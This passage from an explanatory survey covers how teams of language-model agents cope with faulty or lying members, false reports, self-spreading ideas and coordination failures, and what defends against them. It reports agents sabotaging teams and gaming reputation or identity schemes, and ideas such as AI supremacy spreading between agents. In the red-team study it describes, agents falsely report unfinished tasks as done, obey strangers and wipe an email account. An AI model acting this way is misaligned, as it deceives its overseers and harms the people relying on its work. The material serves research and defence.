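| One member always wrong, the others independent | 82% |
| Two members always wrong, the others independent | 51% |
| Three members always wrong | 0% |
| All five always right or wrong together | 80% |

Five agents that always err together do slightly worse than four independent agents with a saboteur among them.

Copies of one language model probably fall between full independence and complete agreement. Suppose one question in ten contains a trap that makes every copy answer wrongly, and that on the other questions each copy independently has an eight-in-nine chance of being right. Each copy is still right 80 per cent of the time, but a majority of five is right only 89 per cent of the time. Adding more copies can never raise this above 90 per cent, whereas a majority of eleven independent agents with the same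 individual accuracy would be right 98.8 per cent of the time.

A designer can check for this by counting how often two agents miss the same question. If each is wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. With the trap, both are wrong on 11 per cent. Using different models may not make the errors independent, because agents can also share instructions or sources. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that sharing models, instructions or sources can each make agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

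Shared errors have an advantage when some members are lying. Against two members that are always wrong, three independent agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time win the vote only when all three are right, which happens 51 per cent of the time. Three equally accurate copies that always agree win 80 per cent of the time.

### One faulty member in a team of language models

Real teams of agents discuss and revise each other's work, so the voting figures are only a baseline. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured what one faulty member does to such a team. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, which had two to five agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions to make it produce errors that are hard to spot, or intercepted its messages and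 had a model corrupt a fifth of the lines. The other agents were not told. The tasks were writing short programs, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating sentences, and judging which of two answers was better.

Performance fell by 23.7 per cent on average in teams that worked as a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 per cent in teams of equals that talked back and forth, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, where one agent sits above others that talk among themselves. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the answer. If so, the benefit comes from having several versions, which a team can also get without a hierarchy. The faulty agent's job also differed between systems. It wrote the code in the chains that wrote programs, and was one of two debaters in front of a judge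 in one of the hierarchies.

The faulty agent did not give the final answer in any of the six systems. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the faulty agent's position matters in Puppeteer, a system in which one controller directs the other agents. On multiple-choice exam questions, giving harmful instructions to an ordinary member reduced accuracy from 84.3 to 77.8 per cent, while giving them to the controller reduced it to 13.7 per cent. So a hierarchy resists faults among the lower members but depends heavily on the agent at the top.

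The type of task mattered about as much as the structure. Huang and colleagues found that one faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6 per cent in programming, 9.9 per cent in arithmetic, 5.4 per cent in judging answers and 4.7 per cent in translation. A single wrong line can break a whole program, while a small error in a translation only makes it slightly worse. In programming, well-formed code that did the wrong thing caused more damage than syntax errors. Small differences between these figures mean little, since the arithmetic test had only 50 questions, and in a few settings the injected errors raised the score.

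Using a stronger model did not protect the team against a member with bad instructions. The rewritten instructions lowered performance by 11.4 per cent with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2 per cent with GPT-4o. The drop was larger with GPT-4o because it was better at following the instruction to make subtle errors.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They told every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector agent that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. But the inspector could also be faulty, and it can rewrite the other agents' messages.

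### Changing who listens to whom

Another approach is to let the communication topology change during the task, so that other agents can stop receiving a bad member's messages. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose how to communicate in each round. An agent can work alone, send its work to everyone, query one colleague, collect everyone's work, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. Jiang and colleagues then replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 2.86 points, from 92.86 to 90.00 per cent, compared with 8.57 points in an older system based on debate and 10.00 points in two others, GPTSwarm and AutoGen.

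The test had only 70 questions, so these drops amount to two, six and seven questions. At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error on 70 questions is about 3.6 points, so the drops are weak evidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the trained agents reduce the influence of an unreliable member, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they do.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across nine benchmarks in *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models*. Attacks on part of the team lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 12.7 per cent in systems with a fixed structure and by less than 5 per cent in systems that adapt their structure to the task.

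This advantage may not survive a second liar. Li and colleagues put up to three liars into teams of five and measured accuracy on the exam questions, in per cent:

| System | No liars | One liar | Two liars | Three liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.3 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 22.2 |
| Debate | 85.0 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 30.7 |
| AFlow, which searches for a good workflow in advance | 85.6 | 79.7 | 52.3 | 19.6 |
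| G-Designer, which designs a structure for each question | 86.3 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| RAPS without reputation | 86.9 | 83.7 | 69.3 | 33.3 |
| RAPS | 88.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 |

Li and colleagues propose a method called RAPS. Of the four rival methods in the table, G-Designer did best with one liar and worst with two or three. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Teams that scored lower must often have followed the liars.

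A plain vote would have beaten several of these systems. One agent working alone answered 81.7 per cent of the questions correctly. If errors are independent, three equally accurate honest agents would all be right on 54.5 per cent of questions. If their errors tend to coincide, that figure would be higher. A vote among five agents, two of them liars, would therefore score at least 54.5 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for G-Designer. Presumably some honest agents adopted the liars' answers during the discussion.

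### Reputation

In RAPS, agents post messages, and software passes each message to the agents whose declared interests match it. Each agent also keeps a reputation score for every other agent and steers its messages away from those with poor reputations. It bases the scores mainly on its own checks of the messages it receives and gives less weight to other agents' reports.

Three liars in a team of five would win any vote. RAPS can still reach 83.0 per cent because the agents recognise many of the wrong answers. The agents check answers with the same language model that produces them, and this model scores 81.7 per cent by itself. So RAPS prevented a collapse, but this team did little better than one honest agent would have done alone. RAPS would give less protection on questions that the model can't check.

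To score each colleague's reputation, an agent keeps a count *x* of the colleague's faults and a count *y* of its good messages, both starting at 1, and estimates the fault rate as *x*/(*x* + *y*). A newcomer starts at one half. After ten good messages the estimate is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If the colleague then begins to lie and the agent detects every lie, it takes ten lies to bring the estimate back to one half, or a hundred if the colleague had first sent a hundred good messages.

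To limit this, RAPS can multiply both old counts by a factor λ of at most 1 before it adds each new observation. With λ = 0.9, even an agent with an endless good record has a fault rate above one half after its seventh lie. But forgetting also helps liars. An agent with an endless record of lies would need only seven good messages to bring its fault rate below one half, if others still sent it work.

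No choice of λ helps against an agent that needs to lie only once. Such an agent could report honestly on a thousand small purchases and then lie about a single large one. The liars in the RAPS experiment did not earn trust before they began to mislead, so the results don't show how well the method handles this strategy.

### Judging each message afresh

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use reputation, so an agent cannot earn trust and then abuse it. Each agent answers the question and sends its answer to its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. It then scores its own answer and each neighbour's between 0 and 1. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number *F*, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The agents repeat this for several rounds. *F* is the largest number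 of bad neighbours that the designer expects any agent to have.

An agent might discard the only link through which good information could reach it. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues use a property of networks called *r*-robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group.

Suppose two teams of four agents are each fully connected, with only one link between the teams. No agent has more than one neighbour in the other team, so the network is at most 1-robust. If every agent may ignore one neighbour, the two agents on the link can ignore each other, and the teams may settle on different answers. In a fully connected network of seven agents, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group, so the network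 is 4-robust. The method requires (*F* + 1)-robustness, so these seven agents can use *F* = 3.

With unsigned messages, the generals would need ten members to cope with three traitors. Lee and colleagues' method needs only seven because it guarantees less. After agents discard answers, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others, and the answers a reliable agent keeps score no lower than the worst answer from a reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the agents agree or are right. Each agent also scores the answers itself, so the guarantee is worth little if the agent can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

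Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each sender reports. Their adversaries always reported full confidence, an attack aimed directly at CP-WBFT. In one test, four honest agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries worked on competition mathematics. The majority of the honest agents reached the right answer on 93.3 per cent of problems under the new method and on 10.0 per cent under CP-WBFT.

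However, the four honest agents had all solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a vote at the start would have scored 100 per cent. The discussion lowered the score by 6.7 percentage points and took 91 model calls, compared with seven for a vote.

Discussion was more useful when the honest agents differed in ability. On another set of mathematics problems, with four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, the weaker agents' scores rose from 42–44 per cent to 55–60 per cent, depending on the network. The stronger agents' scores rose from 68 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent.

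### Adversaries that follow a script

The adversaries in these experiments are mostly language models instructed to answer wrongly. Lee and colleagues instead replayed stored answers from a weaker model, and they acknowledge that they tested only this behaviour. Such adversaries imitate a broken tool or a poorly configured agent reasonably well, but they imitate an intelligent opponent poorly. A model that knows the answers can easily catch an agent that is wrong about everything, whereas a more careful liar would be right most of the time and lie only when it mattered.

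A dishonest member could also adapt to the defence. If the team scores messages with a known language model, the dishonest member could run that model itself, write many versions of a false answer and send the one that scores best. It could also send different answers to different members. This is what makes the generals' problem hard, and an adversary that only replays a stored answer never does it. As with the go programs, the natural test is to freeze a team's defence and train a dishonest member against it, but none of these experiments included that test.

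### When anyone can add members

The 3*f* + 1 bound and the voting figures depend on the number of members, so they mean little if an attacker can create members at will. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party takes part under many identities. With unsigned messages, a group copes only if it has fewer than half as many traitors as honest members. A hundred honest agents can therefore cope with 49 traitors but not 50. If an agent is just a language model with some instructions, an attacker can exceed this limit by registering the same program 50 times, and doubling the number of honest agents only doubles the number of copies needed.

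Signatures don't prevent this, because each false identity can sign its own messages. A receiver can know which identity sent a message without knowing that one person controls all 50. Lee and colleagues' limit of *F* bad neighbours has the same weakness if an attacker can attach new agents to a target.

Agents can also manipulate reputation by using new or false identities. A newcomer to RAPS starts with an estimated fault rate of one half, so any agent with a worse record gains by leaving and coming back under a new name. False identities can also vouch for one another. RAPS agents disregard a report that differs too much from their own opinion unless they trust the witness, but a false identity can earn that trust by behaving well for a while. Starting newcomers with a lower reputation would make returning under a new name less useful, but it would also shut out honest newcomers.

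Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim about what share of bad agents a group can tolerate is incomplete unless the admission rules define who counts as a member. They extend this to systems in which agents create other agents. If a compromised agent divides its work among ten helpers and passes on its corrupted instructions, the group then has eleven bad members instead of one.

The remedy is to make identities scarce. A company can admit only the agents it runs itself. An open marketplace can verify who owns each agent and give each owner one vote, however many agents they bring. It can also require a deposit for every identity, which an attacker forfeits if someone exposes the fraud. With a $100 deposit, 50 false identities put $5,000 at risk. This may be enough to protect a decision worth $1,000 to the attacker, but not one worth $1 million.

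## False reports and how they spread between agents

Deposits and admission rules limit how many identities a dishonest agent can use, but one admitted agent can still mislead the others if they believe its messages. How much they should believe it depends on its goals. In the simplest case, a sender knows something and a listener has to act on it.

### What a costless message can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing, it doesn't bind the sender, and nobody can verify it. Many messages between software agents are like this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

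Suppose a research agent knows how many hours of computing time its job needs. The allocator, a second agent, knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The allocator's ideal grant is exactly what the job needs, while the research agent's ideal is 10 hours more. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the actual grant and its ideal. Exact honest reports can't be an equilibrium, because if the allocator believed every figure, the research agent would add 10 hours. If the allocator then subtracted 10, the research agent would add 20.

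A vaguer message can be believable. Suppose the research agent says only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at *c* hours. The allocator grants the midpoint of the range it hears, which is *c*/2 for "small" and (*c* + 100)/2 for "large". An agent that needs exactly *c* hours must find both grants equally good, so the *c* + 10 hours it wants must lie halfway between them:

*c* + 10 = ½ [*c*/2 + (*c* + 100)/2], which gives *c* = 30

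An agent that reports "small" therefore gets 15 hours, and one that reports "large" gets 65. An agent that needs 30 hours wants 40, which is 25 hours from either grant. Agents that need less prefer 15 and agents that need more prefer 65, so none of them gains by lying.

Sobel and Crawford showed that equilibrium messages always take this form, in which the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but the result stands. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives how many intervals are possible. If the sender wants *b* extra hours on this scale, an equilibrium can have *p* intervals only if *p*(*p* − 1)*b* is less than 50. The last column of the table gives the allocator's root-mean-square error in the best equilibrium.

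| Extra hours the sender wants | Most messages that can carry meaning | Allocator's typical error, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 29 |

A sender who wants just one extra hour causes a typical error of about six hours. This hurts the sender too, because the grants miss its needs by as much. When the two disagree by 25 hours or more, the message conveys nothing. There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the listener ignores it. When interests are completely opposed, every equilibrium gives each side the same payoff as that one, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

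These results assume that the listener knows what the sender wants. Agents built on language models often don't know this and have to work out whom to trust from the messages themselves.

### A lying scout

Anthropic tested this in August 2026. In each episode, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the liar eventually contradicted the honest scouts. A single contradiction shows only that one of two scouts is wrong, but once a second scout contradicts the liar, the listener can tell which scout to ignore.

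As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models came closer to the accuracy of a listener that knows who is lying, and this ordering held in four scenarios. A liar that chose its own lies instead of following a script could avoid lying about the parts of the world that other scouts also see.

### Facts that only one agent holds

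Anthropic's second experiment tested the opposite skill. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. The agents talked and then voted.

Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The other models did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance, presumably because they followed the misleading facts that everyone could see.

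Suppose four agents all know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows one different fact in favour of candidate B. Each agent alone sees three facts for A and one for B, but together they have four for B. To choose B, an agent has to hear the other three agents' private facts and believe them. If it gives those facts half weight, B scores only 2.5 to A's 3, and A wins.

In the scout example, the error comes from trusting a false report. If two honest scouts report that a road takes 20 minutes and the liar reports 50, a listener that averages all three expects 30 minutes and may choose a slower road. Ignoring the odd report corrects this. Anthropic concludes that making agents more suspicious in general would help with the first problem and worsen the second.

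A better rule would look at what the agents disagree about. The lying scout contradicts what others have seen on the same road, whereas the colleague with a private fact disagrees only with their conclusion. So an agent can distrust sources whose observations conflict with other people's and still listen to sources who only reach a different conclusion. The rule fails when a liar invents a fact that nobody else can check. The listener then has to consider the sender's interests and past record. Anthropic compares this to how courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

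More trust might not fix the second problem either. Groups can fail because agents disbelieve a private fact or because the agent who has it never mentions it, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these causes.

### Corrupted reports in a coordination game

False reports can also prevent cooperation between agents whose interests mostly agree. Dean's slides show how much honest talk can achieve, using the example of villagers who can each hunt or stay at home. The hunt succeeds only if everyone goes, and success is worth 1 to each villager. Each villager has a private cost of hunting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to slightly more than 1, say 1.1. Without communication, the only equilibrium is that nobody hunts, because each villager doubts that the others will go and knows that they have the same doubts.

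If the villagers first announce "yes" or "no", those with costs of at most 1 can say "yes", and everyone hunts if the vote is unanimous. With five villagers, this happens 62 per cent of the time. But a villager whose cost exceeds 1 loses nothing by saying "yes" and staying at home, and the other four then bear the costs of a hunt that fails.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the reports in a similar game, using groups drawn from seven language models. In the main setting, five agents chose "stag" or "hare" in turn, and each saw the earlier choices. Stag paid 4 if at least three agents chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always paid 2. Assuming the others choose independently, an agent should therefore choose stag if it thinks each of them is at least 39 per cent likely to do so. After an agent designated as corrupted had chosen, software reversed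 its choice, had the model write a new justification, and showed the other agents only the altered version.

The group succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds with one corrupted agent, but in only 12 per cent with four. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals, which also changed the actions that counted in the game. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag choice is left. Judged by their original choices, groups with four corrupted members would still have succeeded in 78 per cent of rounds.

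The fall from 97 to 78 per cent better indicates how much the false reports misled the agents, although this setting had no matching run without corruption. The agents seemed to respond to the reports they read. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose stag when the share of earlier stag reports was 20 points higher. A cleaner test would falsify the reports without changing the actions, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work.

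### When recipients pass a report on

So far, each false report has come directly from its source. If the recipients repeat it, it can reach agents that have never dealt with the source. A branching process, the standard model of the early stages of an epidemic, describes when this happens. Suppose each agent that believes a report sends it to *n* others, and each recipient believes it and passes it on with probability *p*. Each carrier then produces an average of

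*R* = *n* × *p*

new carriers. With five recipients and *p* = 0.3, *R* is 1.5, and the tenth generation has 58 carriers on average. With *p* = 0.15, *R* is 0.75, and the report reaches about four carriers in total, counting the first, before it dies out. Halving *p* is enough to stop the spread here, but agents that then message ten others instead of five bring *R* back to 1.5.

An *R* above 1 makes growth possible but not certain. With *R* = 1.5, there is a 17 per cent chance that none of the first five recipients passes the report on, and a 32 per cent chance that it dies out at some point. In a small team, growth also stops once everyone has heard the report.

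The calculation assumes that recipients decide independently, and copies of one model probably don't. Suppose all five recipients believe the report 30 per cent of the time, and all five reject it otherwise. *R* is still 1.5, but the report now stops at the first step 70 per cent of the time. A tester who ran such a system three times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no spread.

The communication topology determines *n*. In a chain, each agent passes messages to only one other, so *R* can't exceed 1, and a false report eventually dies out unless every agent is certain to believe it. In a star, all messages go through a hub. Suppose the hub has 20 outer agents and *p* is 0.3. A report from one outer agent convinces the hub 30 per cent of the time, and the hub then convinces 5.7 of the other 19 on average, so the report convinces an average of 1.7 other outer agents. If the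 hub believed only one such report in twenty, that average would fall to 0.3, so a careful hub can protect the whole group, provided nobody compromises it.

A false note in shared memory reaches more agents the longer it stays there. Suppose two new agents read the note each day, and each has a 15 per cent chance of believing it and writing a similar note elsewhere. The note then produces 0.3 new notes a day on average, so *R* is 0.9 if somebody deletes it after three days and 1.2 if it stays for four. Yang and colleagues point out that stored information can influence agents again after the original interaction has ended.

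### Ideas selected for their ability to spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how ideas spread in teams of language-model agents. A "mind virus" here is an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To find effective ones, the researchers had a language model write variations on a message, kept the versions that spread best, and repeated the process. The ideas ranged from whale conservation to AI supremacy over people.

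In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them carried the idea and could send only direct messages. Another agent counted as converted if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file at the end. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and susceptibility varied greatly by model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were susceptible to the AI-supremacy idea, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Topology also affected adoption. When the carrier could reach only one agent, and that agent could reach the rest, adoption was low because the idea usually failed at the second step.

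In the second set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. Some ideas survived up to ten meetings in a row, but their content often changed. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended as a remark about the operating system the agents ran on. Ideas didn't spread more slowly as their original content faded, so a monitor that searches for the original claim could miss later versions of it.

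Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them. In the branching model, if a warning lowered *p* from 0.3 to 0.03, an idea could grow only if each carrier messaged more than 33 agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson therefore calls these risks easy to mitigate at present, but adds that they may seem so partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among real agents. As with the go programs, a demanding test would evolve new messages against agents that already have the warning.

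Warnings may also do little to stop spread that involves no recognisable idea. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models became more antisocial just from interacting with other models. Repeating their original instructions often made this worse, whereas reinforcing traits the models already had reduced it. Anderson also describes a subliminal form of spread that would be much harder to filter or monitor. He notes that agents in the Hugging Face attack cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

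Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* takes a more worried view, describing spread during use as the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims. An AI could pass its tests with largely benign motivations and acquire dangerous ones afterwards. Warnings have worked against planted, openly stated ideas, but this is only weak evidence that they would prevent such spread, because in a real case nobody would know in advance what to warn about.

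### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. The researchers were free to try to break the agents. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

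The eleven resulting case studies include agents that passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to other agents, obeyed people who weren't their owners, and were deceived by false identities. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent, asked to delete an email containing a secret, had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email account and lost access to its own mail. Other agents that received a false report of a finished task would have no reason to suspect the sender's motives, so the theory of cheap talk wouldn't help them, and they would need to check the state of the system.

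The agents could also edit their own memory files and operating instructions, which the software fed back into the model at every turn, including any false report an agent had written there. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often each one happens. They also ignored the software's security advice to keep untrusted people away from the agents' chat channels. Their results show that these failures can occur in a realistic deployment, but can't be used to estimate *p*.

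### Provenance, authority and quarantine

One defence is to record each claim's provenance, meaning where it came from. Suppose five agents report that a supplier is insolvent, and each report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, five independent reports make the claim 99.9 per cent likely. If all five agents are repeating the same web page, their reports count as one, and the claim is only 80 per cent likely. An agent can tell these cases apart by counting original sources instead of messages.

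Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that would record each change to something an agent relies on, the evidence for the change and how reliable the source is. The system would limit or reject changes with weak evidence and strong signs of manipulation. This would help with a problem they describe, in which an agent stores an early mistake as an assumption and later treats it as confirmation. They acknowledge that false alarms and scale are obstacles.

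Agents can easily lose track of where a claim came from when they summarise one another's work in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues warn that every exchange can be valid by itself while a summary drops the origin that a later decision depends on. Knowing where a claim came from also doesn't make it true. If agents act only on claims with two independent sources, they will ignore the private facts that Anthropic's groups needed. A reasonable compromise is to let a single-source claim influence the discussion but require confirmation before anyone acts on it irreversibly.

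Limits on authority reduce the damage from a false report without reducing its spread. Suppose a research agent reads a web page containing a false instruction to pay an invoice and includes it in a summary for an agent that can make payments. If the paying agent treats the summary as a colleague's request, the stranger who wrote the page gains access to the company's money. The system should instead give the instruction only the authority of its original source, and a web page has none. This works only if the summary records where the instruction came from, and it doesn't protect against false information that an authorised person passes on in good faith.

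Quarantine, which cuts off an agent that has started to spread false reports, has to happen quickly. With *R* = 1.5, an average of eight agents will have believed a report by the third generation after the first carrier, so isolating only the source then achieves little. Shared memory also needs cleaning, including any notes that other agents derived from the false report. Finding those notes requires a record of each note's provenance.

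The agents in a group are also poor judges of whom to isolate. In some runs by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had adopted a harmful idea urged each other to cut off those that hadn't. A person or system outside the group should therefore hold the power to quarantine. But an overseer that can read every message and block any agent is also a valuable target, and Yang and colleagues caution that broad oversight concentrates sensitive information and control in one place.

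## Coordination failures among agents with compatible goals

Agents that are honest and competent and agree on what they want can still fail to cooperate, because each has to act on a guess about what the others will do.

### The stag hunt

Suppose a group of agents can take on a joint project that gives each of them a payoff of 4 if everyone delivers and 0 if anyone doesn't. Each agent can instead do a safe task alone, which always gives a payoff of 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Since 0.75 × 4 = 3, joining makes sense only if the project is at least 75 per cent likely to succeed.

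If each partner independently delivers 95 per cent of the time, the probability that all of them deliver is 0.95⁵ = 0.774 with five partners and 0.95⁶ = 0.735 with six. An agent that is sure of its own work should therefore join if it has five partners, for an average payoff of 3.10, but not if it has six, when the average falls to 2.94. The sixth partner is as reliable as the other five, so testing each agent alone would reveal no fault.

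The partners' failures might also coincide, for example if they all depend on one server that is down 5 per cent of the time. The project then succeeds 95 per cent of the time no matter how many partners there are. Shared failures make a majority vote less reliable, but they help here because the project needs every partner to succeed.

Agents' doubts about each other can stop a project even when all of them are perfectly reliable. An agent with six partners should join only if it thinks each of them is at least 95.3 per cent likely to join. With 50 partners, the threshold rises to 99.4 per cent.

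With reliable agents, "everyone joins" and "everyone plays safe" are both Nash equilibria, and the problem of determining which one a group will reach is called equilibrium selection. "Everyone joins" is payoff-dominant because it gives every agent a higher payoff. But in a group of two, "everyone plays safe" is risk-dominant, because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to join or stay out expects 2 from joining and 3 from the safe task.

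Talking can help agents reach the better equilibrium. An agent that intends to play safe gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to join. A promise to join is therefore easier to believe than a request for computing time from an agent that always wants more.

### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

Groups often solve coordination problems with a convention, an equilibrium that everyone expects because everyone has followed it before. Driving on the left is an example. Agents that train together can also develop conventions, but these may be useless with anyone else. Working with partners an agent never trained with is called zero-shot coordination.

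Suppose two agents each choose one of six channels. Five are identical and the sixth looks different. The agents score 10 if they choose the same one of the five, 9 if they both choose the sixth, and 0 otherwise. A pair trained by self-play will settle on one of the five and score 10 every time. But agents from separate training runs may have settled on different channels. If each of the five is equally likely, two such agents will match one time in five and score 2 on average. They would have scored 9 by both choosing the sixth channel, which they could have picked out without any shared history.

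Language models have an advantage here because they learned many of the same conventions from human text. But they still have to agree on smaller matters, such as whether a pair of coordinates gives the row or the column first. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance models lose when they have to combine information through conversation. They gave one agent a complete puzzle, such as a maze or a scheduling problem. They then split the same information between two copies of the model, which could exchange messages. The collaboration tax is the difference between the two scores:

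tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of the pair

Across 32 puzzles and eleven models, pairs scored on average 28 per cent lower than models working alone, and the weakest models' scores fell by about half. The drop was largest for spatial puzzles such as mazes. In scheduling and similar puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone.

The difficulty was mostly in the conversation. When one agent received both halves as separate, partial descriptions, it kept 93 to 99 per cent of its full score. Sun and colleagues identified four stages at which pairs went wrong:

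- grounding: an agent states something that neither agent's information supports;
- querying: neither agent asks the other for a missing fact;
- integration: they commit to an answer before putting the two halves together;
- re-derivation: the partner accepts the answer without working through it again.

In one failure of grounding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls on its street map with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner never challenged the list, and the two agreed on a route based on it. In a failure of re-derivation, DeepSeek V4 Pro drew a combined map with a wall on one square, then described that square as open and planned its route through it. It ended the conversation in that message, so its partner had no chance to object. Two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages.

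Sun and colleagues then instructed the agents to give a source for every figure, ask a specific question, write out the combined facts, and have the partner redo the calculation before they finished. This closed 38 per cent of the gap (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 52). In the spatial puzzles, the full instructions closed 27 per cent of the gap, but only 2 per cent when the instruction to redo the calculation was left out. These results come from pairs of agents solving artificial puzzles. More capable models also lost less to coordination, so models newer than Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may lose less still.

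### When every agent has the same idea

Some tasks require agents to do different things rather than follow a shared convention, and copies of one model are bad at this. When 30 of Anthropic's agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". If all 30 had picked at random from 10,000 names, the chance of any two matching would have been about 4 per cent. In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

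Agents that follow the same deterministic rule and see the same information can't divide up work, because whatever one chooses, the others choose too. They need something to tell them apart, such as a serial number, a random draw or the order in which they arrived.

Being alike could in principle help agents in a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice is certain that Bob will choose as she does, the only possible outcomes are one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both defect. Some decision theorists argue that she should then stay silent. Anthropic's agents did not benefit in this way, since they all defected in the same round of their repeated game.

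In the most extreme case, Anthropic asked agents to manage a job queue on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

This can be modelled as a congestion game, in which a resource becomes less useful to each agent as total use rises. Suppose a system can do 100 units of work a second. Reading a request takes one unit and running a job takes ten, and the system divides jobs among agents in proportion to their requests. Each of ten agents can send either 1 or 30 requests a second. If all ten send one, the system spends 10 units on reading and runs nine jobs a second, or 0.9 per agent. An agent that switches to 30 requests gets 4.7 jobs a second and leaves the others with 0.16 each. A second and a third agent also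 gain by switching, but after the third switches, the system runs only 0.3 jobs a second.

A fourth agent would gain nothing by switching, so agents that switched one at a time would stop at three. But agents that reason alike may all switch at once. Reading their requests would then take 300 units a second, and the system would run no jobs. No agent could fix this alone, because the other nine would still send 270 requests. Everyone switching is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it is the worst outcome for every agent.

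Limiting each agent to one request per second would restore the nine jobs regardless of the agents' goals, as long as they couldn't get around the limit by creating more identities. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, though it says this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. The ratio of requests to accepted jobs may exaggerate the damage, since the system might have had room for only a few hundred jobs.

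### An agent for each user, or one for everyone

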